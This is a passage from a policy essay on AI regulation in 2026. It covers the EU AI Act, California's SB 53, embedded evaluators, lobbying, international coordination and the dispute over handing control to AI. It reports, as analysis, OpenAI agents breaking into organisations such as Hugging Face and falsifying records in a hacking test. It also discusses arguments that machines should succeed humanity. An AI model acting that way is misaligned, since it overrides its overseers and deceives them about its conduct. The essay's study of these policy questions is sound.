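3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk.
4. It can restrict sales of the model in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw it.

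The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office began in October by asking developers of the most advanced models around the world about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor what people do with their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations, had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. A company can be fined for a poor answer to a formal request, whereas it risks little with an informal one.

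The Act does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Officials have to notice a problem and act on it, which takes skilled staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

### California's lighter version

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

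California's SB 53 largely lets each developer decide what its safety framework contains, so a developer can limit what it is held to by promising little. The law gives no official the power to block a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the breach of Hugging Face did neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records in a test meant to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that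 counts. The definition should be wider, because it may not cover the best-known AI incident of the law's first year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator that receives a safety report still has to check whether it is accurate. Research on corporate crime suggests that regular inspection deters companies somewhat better than punishment does. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

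Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. At OpenAI, for example, the alarms worked before the breach, but people misjudged them.

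Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's agents. Six of them work with company equipment. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. These are the published terms for three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
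| Access | Employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Who publishes | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
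| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The terms are known from the evaluators and from press reports. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports the lack of a veto, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Anthropic's right to require redactions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused.

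According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

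METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and an evaluation that sped up the race would be bad for safety. But the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of what it concluded.

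METR published a disagreement with Anthropic, its host, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had agreed to terms that allowed METR to publish this, which a company that wanted only flattering reviews would not have done.

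Money is another weak point. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power and a workspace, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for similar work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, does its assessments at OpenAI primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

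*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of AI evaluation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

AI evaluators cannot order either company to change, whereas American bank examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to do so. The evaluators do publish more than bank examiners, who mostly keep their findings secret. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over OpenAI but is not a public body. To combine the strengths of both systems, a law could require evaluators to send the full report to a regulator and publish a redacted one.

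### What lawmakers delayed, dropped or weakened

Bryson and Theodorou claim that political will is missing, not knowledge. If they are right, we would expect to find lawmakers rejecting rules they could have adopted and enforced. We can check this against several cases.

An EU amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The main official reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow. European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering these. Several countries were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

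In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, also pressed the Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. The standards were still late then, so the timing does not show whether they or the companies' pressure mattered more. Company employees do much of the work on standards committees, so the lateness of the standards may partly reflect how much effort the industry put in.

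The amendment delayed only some of the EU's rules. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still started on time, and the amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The EU seems to have kept the rules it was ready to enforce and delayed the rest. A lack of political will explains more of the decision in 2025 to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which needed no technical standards.

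California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, the weaker bill he signed a year later, requires neither audits nor a shutdown capability, but it still singles out models by size.

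The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating. These were the main attempts:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | A similar override, proposed for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order from President Trump, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | State laws remain in force unless a court or Congress sets them aside |

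Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed the November attempt, including those of Republican states such as Utah, Idaho and Tennessee (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They wanted to keep their power to protect residents while Congress worked on its own rules.

There is a reasonable case for federal override. Fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for a small company, and a dangerous model can cause harm outside the state where its developer trained it. But the 2025 attempts would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules, so they are fairly clear examples of unwillingness to regulate.

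### The leaked bill and the November plan

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a different outline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post for investors, describes in some detail:

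- Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just before they sell it, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties with a licence, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access like an employee's.
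- Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. This is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human guidance.
- An agency could hold back a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

The outline is stronger than the leaked bill on every point where the two can be compared:

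| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | Would need no licence | Agencies, or third parties with a licence |
| Blocking a model | Only if the government showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk | By an administrative process, and during training as well as before release |
| State laws | Would override some of them | Federal law would mainly set a minimum |

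Parekh thinks the power to stop training comes close to requiring a licence to train, and that it got the least attention of anything in the essay. That power would go further than the AI Act, whose strongest measures are about access to the European market.

In September Amodei had also raised the idea of limiting the computing power developers use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward developers for making a model safer. But these thresholds depend more on good tests, and officials can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's ability to deceive them.

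凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei conceded that the leaked text should not have looked like a finished bill and that its override of state law was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. Whether the company changed its mind on its own or because of its critics, public exposure led to a better proposal than private drafting had.

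### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. A rule that slows every developer helps whoever is ahead, and audits burden start-ups more than large developers, which can spread the cost over billions in sales.

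People who want regulation share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

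The charge is easier to judge from a proposal's text than from its sponsor's motives. A captured law would typically protect existing companies from lawsuits, replace stricter rules and burden newcomers. The leaked bill would have replaced stricter rules, but the November outline does not. Amodei also writes that compliance should not shield a company from liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But he wants companies to pay only when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". This is a negligence standard, which is less generous to victims than the strict liability in Europe's new product directive.

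The effect on newcomers depends on details that nobody has written yet. If the duties applied only to frontier developers, most start-ups would never face them, but a challenger would bear the full cost just as it caught up with Anthropic. Legislators could reduce that problem by paying for the tests from a levy on sales.

Sacks also doubts that there is much to regulate. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he told the network fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) adds that he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off much of the alarm, was "orchestrated". His more useful objection, given in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), is that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

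AI companies can slow down without a law requiring it, and to some extent they have. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as an earlier post by Parekh notes. A sceptic could read the difference as hypocrisy, but one would also expect it from a company that would accept a long delay if its rivals had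 to accept it too. If the companies agreed on a delay among themselves, they might break competition law.

### Lobbying and public opinion

Companies spend heavily to influence these decisions. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its total for 2023. The digital industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels by October 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence. Their figures cover all digital issues, not just AI.

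Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore divided over regulation, and political spending does not always succeed, as the 99 to 1 vote shows.

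Opinion polls show clear support for regulation. In spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

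Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026, and neither question mentioned job losses or competition with China. The polls also do not measure how much people care about AI rules, and someone who favours them can still vote on the price of food. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules for data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. But people can object to a data centre because of its electricity use or noise without having a view on whether humans can control the AI models it runs.

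Regulation therefore seems to have enough public support, but legislators who act on that support have to spend time on a subject that few voters put first, against opponents who care about it a great deal.

### Unwilling, or afraid to go first

A government may also hold back because it fears that other countries will not follow. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and it differs from plain unwillingness. The scores below are invented, with country A's result first:

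| | B regulates | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A regulates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both regulate. A country that regulates alone scores 0, because its companies fall behind and it still suffers from accidents abroad. If neither regulates, each scores 2, and neither can do better by regulating alone. Two governments that want regulation can therefore remain without it.

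Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B regulating. A expects 4*p* from regulating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from not regulating, so it should regulate only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If A thinks the chance is 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from regulating and 2.6 from not regulating, so it does not regulate.

Several measures could change that decision:

| Measure | Effect on the scores | How sure A must be that B will regulate |
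| --- | --- | --- |
| None | As above | More than 67% |
| Verification | None, but A can see what B is doing | More than 67%, which is easier to reach |
| Market access: a country that regulates shuts out unregulated products | Regulating alone scores 1, not 0; holding out against a country that regulates scores 2, not 3 | More than 33% |
| A treaty that costs a country 3 points if it fails to regulate | Not regulating scores 0 or −1 | A should regulate in any case |

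The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was largely about verification. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Inspectors might, for example, check how large data centres use their chips. Training runs are hard to hide completely because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use without learning company secrets. The United States and China have taken a much smaller step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions in a footnote.

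The EU already uses access to its market to regulate AI. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so European rules do not put European companies at a disadvantage at home. This works less well for a model that a company keeps to itself, such as the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have lost nothing if the EU had barred that model from its market.

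Treaties are the most powerful measure in theory, but few have penalties large enough to matter. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed it that day. Canada and Japan signed later, but China did not. Countries that join must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess its risks and give people a way to seek a remedy.

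The treaty lets each government apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or deal with companies by other means, and doesn't require governments to apply it to national security. Members report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty provides no inspectors, fines or trade benefits. In the table's terms, it may make A slightly more confident about B, but it hardly changes the scores. Five signatories had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and none had done so a year after the signing ceremony.

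### Telling the two apart

The assurance problem offers a way to test a government's claim that it hasn't regulated AI only because it is afraid to go first. If the claim is true, the government should welcome verification and regulate once it is confident that others will. A government that would rather profit while others regulate might gain more by holding out. In that case, assurance that others will regulate would make it less likely to do so itself. A government that thinks the rules are harmful would refuse whatever its rivals did.

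Sacks's objections are of the last kind. He thinks the fears are exaggerated and the companies self-interested, and neither point depends on China. Amodei's concern is closer to the assurance problem. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he supports coordination with China alongside limits on its access to advanced chips. Those limits make coordination harder, since China has less reason to accept inspectors from a country trying to hold it back.

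New York's MyCity chatbot shows that regulation often fails even when no rival stands to gain from it. No other city would have benefited if New York had switched the chatbot off. Most rules on hiring software, incident reporting and evaluators' access would cost companies something, but they would not decide a race between countries either. Fear of going first is a much better excuse for not slowing down frontier research, where a few months can matter.

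A more direct test of political will is coming in Congress, where Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the session that begins in January 2027. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature.

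## Disagreement over whether humans should stay in charge

Even a legislator with plenty of political will has to decide whose interests an AI law should serve. Bryson and Theodorou consider this the most threatening part of the problem. They write that consensus on any human-centred approach needs "at least some measure of agreement on broad existential concerns". They make this claim in their chapter's abstract and never defend it directly, but their replies to opponents show what they meant.

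### What a human-centred policy takes for granted

Leaving final authority with people assumes some view of what humanity is for, whose interests count, and what should outlast us. Someone who thinks humanity exists to create its successors has little reason to keep those successors under control. Someone who thinks machines can suffer will object to laws that weigh only human interests. People who care mainly about results may ask why humans should keep final authority once a machine makes better decisions.

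Bryson and Theodorou explain the wish for successors psychologically. People know that they will die, and that civilisations and species do too, so some put their hope in "artefactual progeny", machines as descendants. They reply that the average artefact wears out sooner than a human or even a chimpanzee, and that AI is as physical as any other artefact. They think it "phenomenally unlikely" that a purely mechanical lineage would outlast the human one.

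Comparing lifespans proves little, because software can move to a new computer when the old one fails. Machines depend on mines, power stations and chip factories that people run, but this argument will be weaker if AI systems learn to run those facilities. In any case, some people who want machines to succeed us don't much care how long the machines last.

### Machines as successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for it rather than fear it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) considers Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* the best account of the impulse to welcome human extinction. Davis calls humanity a "bootloader",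 the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

Elon Musk now uses the same image. According to Teslo, he first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page. He has since said that a "biological bootloader" could count it as a great success if superintelligence reached the stars. (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking.)

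The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). In his view, people have a strong reason to make the future much better if they can do so without sacrificing much themselves. They may one day be able to design artificial creatures whose lives go much better than human lives. Because the planet's resources are limited, he concluded that people should then let their species end and leave the resources to those creatures.

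Bryson and Theodorou see no sense in having machines enjoy life for us, but Shiller's creatures would enjoy it for themselves. His argument has other weak points. If the creatures felt nothing, the planet would contain no good lives of the kind he wants, and nobody knows how to check whether they feel anything. He also has to treat the end of the human species as a small loss, which most parents would dispute. Teslo thinks few people hold this view, though she has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

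### Leaving decisions to the better judge

A more common view is that people should survive but let AI make many of their decisions. Its supporters argue that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) describes their broader argument that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, keeping humans in control would be irrational, and perhaps wrong. They have a point, since a human reviewer who overrules an accurate system can add more errors than they remove.

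Critics call the most ambitious version "handoverism", the idea that humanity should entrust its whole future to AI. The writer Scott Alexander describes five forms of it in *Against Against Handover* (2026), which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power, since a night-watchman state in political theory does little beyond protecting people from violence, theft and fraud. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the last form, God. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning it had the right goals, he would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

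Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. "Better" is also hard to define. People can compare two drivers by counting crashes, because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but they disagree about what to count when comparing two abortion laws. A fully aligned AI would need an answer, and whoever trained it would have supplied one or chosen how it should find one. Handing over control therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement about goals, and it lets far fewer people settle it.

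People could delegate decisions to AI and keep final authority if they could take the decisions back. Patients let surgeons decide where to cut but can refuse the operation, and governments let central banks set interest rates but parliaments can change the banks' mandates. Using a driverless taxi leaves people with that authority, while Alexander's fifth form apparently gives it up.

### Could people owe anything to an AI system?

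In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, meaning that they matter morally in their own right. They do not claim that any AI system is conscious, but consciousness is one of two routes they describe. Some scientific theories tie it to features that engineers could build into a computer, such as a "global workspace" that shares information across a mind. The other route is robust agency, the ability to pursue goals on the basis of something like beliefs, desires and reasoning, which might matter morally even without feelings. They want AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of either, and prepare policies for treating those systems with appropriate concern.

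Bryson had argued the opposite in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She reasoned that people decide what robots are like, so they should build robots to which they owe nothing. Bryson and Theodorou agree that nothing should suffer unnecessarily, and conclude that engineers should design AI that cannot suffer and keep backups, so that damaging a machine destroys nothing unique.

They also distrust the usual evidence for feelings in machines. People mostly feel empathy for whatever resembles them, and a machine can imitate human attitudes without having any. In a 2017 study that Bryson co-wrote, a program had only counted which words appear together online, but it associated pleasantness with flowers more than with insects, as people do. Long, Sebo and colleagues also warn against trusting what a chatbot says about its feelings, since it learned to talk from human writing.

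The two sides disagree about whether designers can follow Bryson's advice. Nobody knows which designs rule out suffering, so a company might create a moral patient by accident. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed in 2015 that people avoid building AI whose moral status is unclear. Bryson and many people who worry about AI welfare could both accept that rule, but companies that build language models are arguably breaking it already.

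Mistakes about whether a model can suffer do harm in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to suffer, and that 10 million copies are running. The expected number of sufferers is 10,000, which seems to justify some cheap precautions. But the copies are alike, so probably either all of them suffer or none does, in which case there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the precautions help nobody. Expensive precautions are harder to justify, especially if they weaken people's control of the model or help its owner escape liability.

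Bryson and Theodorou put off the question of machine experience "until humanity has agreed to avoid the suffering of rats and cows". This is a fair criticism of people who worry about chatbots while eating beef, but it is a poor reason to ignore machines, because mistreating cows does not excuse mistreating anything else.

### The dispute of November 2026

These questions had mostly interested philosophers and AI researchers, but in autumn 2026 company leaders began arguing about them in public. In October, Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how a free society can preserve individual agency, gave a lecture at Harvard. He said the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience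 to reject this consensus and said people in the industry shared it because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from the lecture, appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November with a note that the views were Ball's own.

A week later Axios published Mills's report. Citing unnamed sources, she wrote that "a common view inside Anthropic" was that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. Later in the article, she reported that some employees had come to agree that people would safely transfer authority to such systems, and often should. The headline's phrase, "surrendering human free will", is a much stronger claim than either of these.

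Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps in ways derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

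The rival executives she quoted did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

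Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between governing a society and completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), but had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He would accept limits even on such tasks, for example if automation eliminated jobs faster than people could adapt, or if AI built its own successors with too little supervision.

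Anthropic's chief executive also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, so the two chief executives say the same thing about who should govern.

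People disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, and adds that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, also disavows the silent consensus. Nobody has published a count of how many Anthropic employees support handover. Williams cites Teslo's figure of 30 to 40 per cent among AI safety people, but this is the personal estimate of a writer who had moved to San Francisco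 three weeks earlier.

### Does the distinction hold?

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, which goes where its passenger wants. It is less clear for distributing economic resources, which he raised as a possibility in 2024, because that is much of what governments do.

Delegating individual tasks to AI can also add up to the slow loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. An official who asks an AI system for a draft budget every year, and no longer knows enough to change it, still signs the budget but hardly governs. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, sees small versions of this in daily life, such as a speaker whose slides Claude had obviously written, or a friend who set a speedrun record by prompting Claude to play a video game he had never run himself. Each person in these examples could have stopped at any time, and none gave up control of a society.

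Much of the dispute is over whether humans can stay in charge, rather than whether they should. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option after superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids handing control to AI without being just as bad. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, believes that people could stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor misaligned AI and keep ahead of it, though not on the current path. All three would apparently prefer human control if they could have it. Bryson and Theodorou thought engineers had largely settled whether it is possible.

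### Agreeing on rules for different reasons

People who disagree about ends may still be able to agree on a law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often accept a rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, people can vote for the same law to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

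Supporters of human control also have different reasons, and they can support a rule that keeps a person in charge without agreeing on why. Bryson and Theodorou want it because there must be someone the law can punish, and Amodei appeals to self-determination. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who mainly fears for his job.

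In John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), citizens with different religions and philosophies reach an "overlapping consensus" when each finds moral reasons in their own outlook to support the same principles of justice. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. A successionist who accepts human control because machines are not yet ready to take over has agreed only to a *modus vivendi*.

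Individuals will differ, but these are the answers that each position seems to imply:

| Rule | People keep final authority | AI decides where it decides better | Machines should succeed us | AI may be a moral patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deployer pays for harm its system does | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes |
| People can stop a system that is hurting someone | Yes | Yes, unless they often stop it wrongly | Yes, for now | Yes, as they can stop a violent person |
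| An owner can delete a system at will | Yes | Yes | Not if it is a worthy successor | No |
| Nobody builds superintelligence until it is controllable | Yes | Usually | No | Usually |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | Some | No | No | Some |

Liability for harm is the easiest issue to settle without agreeing on humanity's purpose. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, its owner should pay whether that purpose is to serve God, to flourish or to build better machines. Most rules on logs, labels and inspections don't depend on the answer either, so legislators could write them without first deciding it. For these rules, Bryson and Theodorou ask for more agreement than a society needs.

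### Switching off a machine that may suffer

A stop button is compatible with concern for AI welfare as long as people use it to prevent harm. Deleting a system because it is out of date, or retraining it because its answers annoy customers, is harder to reconcile with that concern. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims acknowledged in a 2025 paper that AI safety and AI welfare can conflict, because safety researchers confine, deceive, alter and delete systems in ways that would be wrong if the systems were moral patients.

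Backups help people agree on how to shut down AI models even when they disagree about whether the models can suffer. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for as long as the company exists. People who doubt that Claude can suffer can regard this as cheap record-keeping, while others can regard it as pausing a retired model. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same practice for different reasons. Bryson and Theodorou's advice to back up AI would also support the practice.

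The compromise doesn't help if being retrained is itself a harm, or if the system has a claim to keep running, which would cost money indefinitely. Rawls can't settle this either, because his principles are for citizens who cooperate with one another, and he left aside what people owe to animals. An overlapping consensus among citizens depends on already knowing who the citizens are. On this point Bryson and Theodorou are right that people have to agree on who counts, or at least accept a procedure for deciding it.

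### Building superintelligence

People who disagree about superintelligence cannot simply each follow their own view, because a single company that built it could change the future of people who never agreed to it. Neighbours can follow different religions because one family's worship does not convert the others.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The more than 100,000 people who have signed are a varied group, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent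 said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

Polls from autumn 2026 point the same way:

- In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
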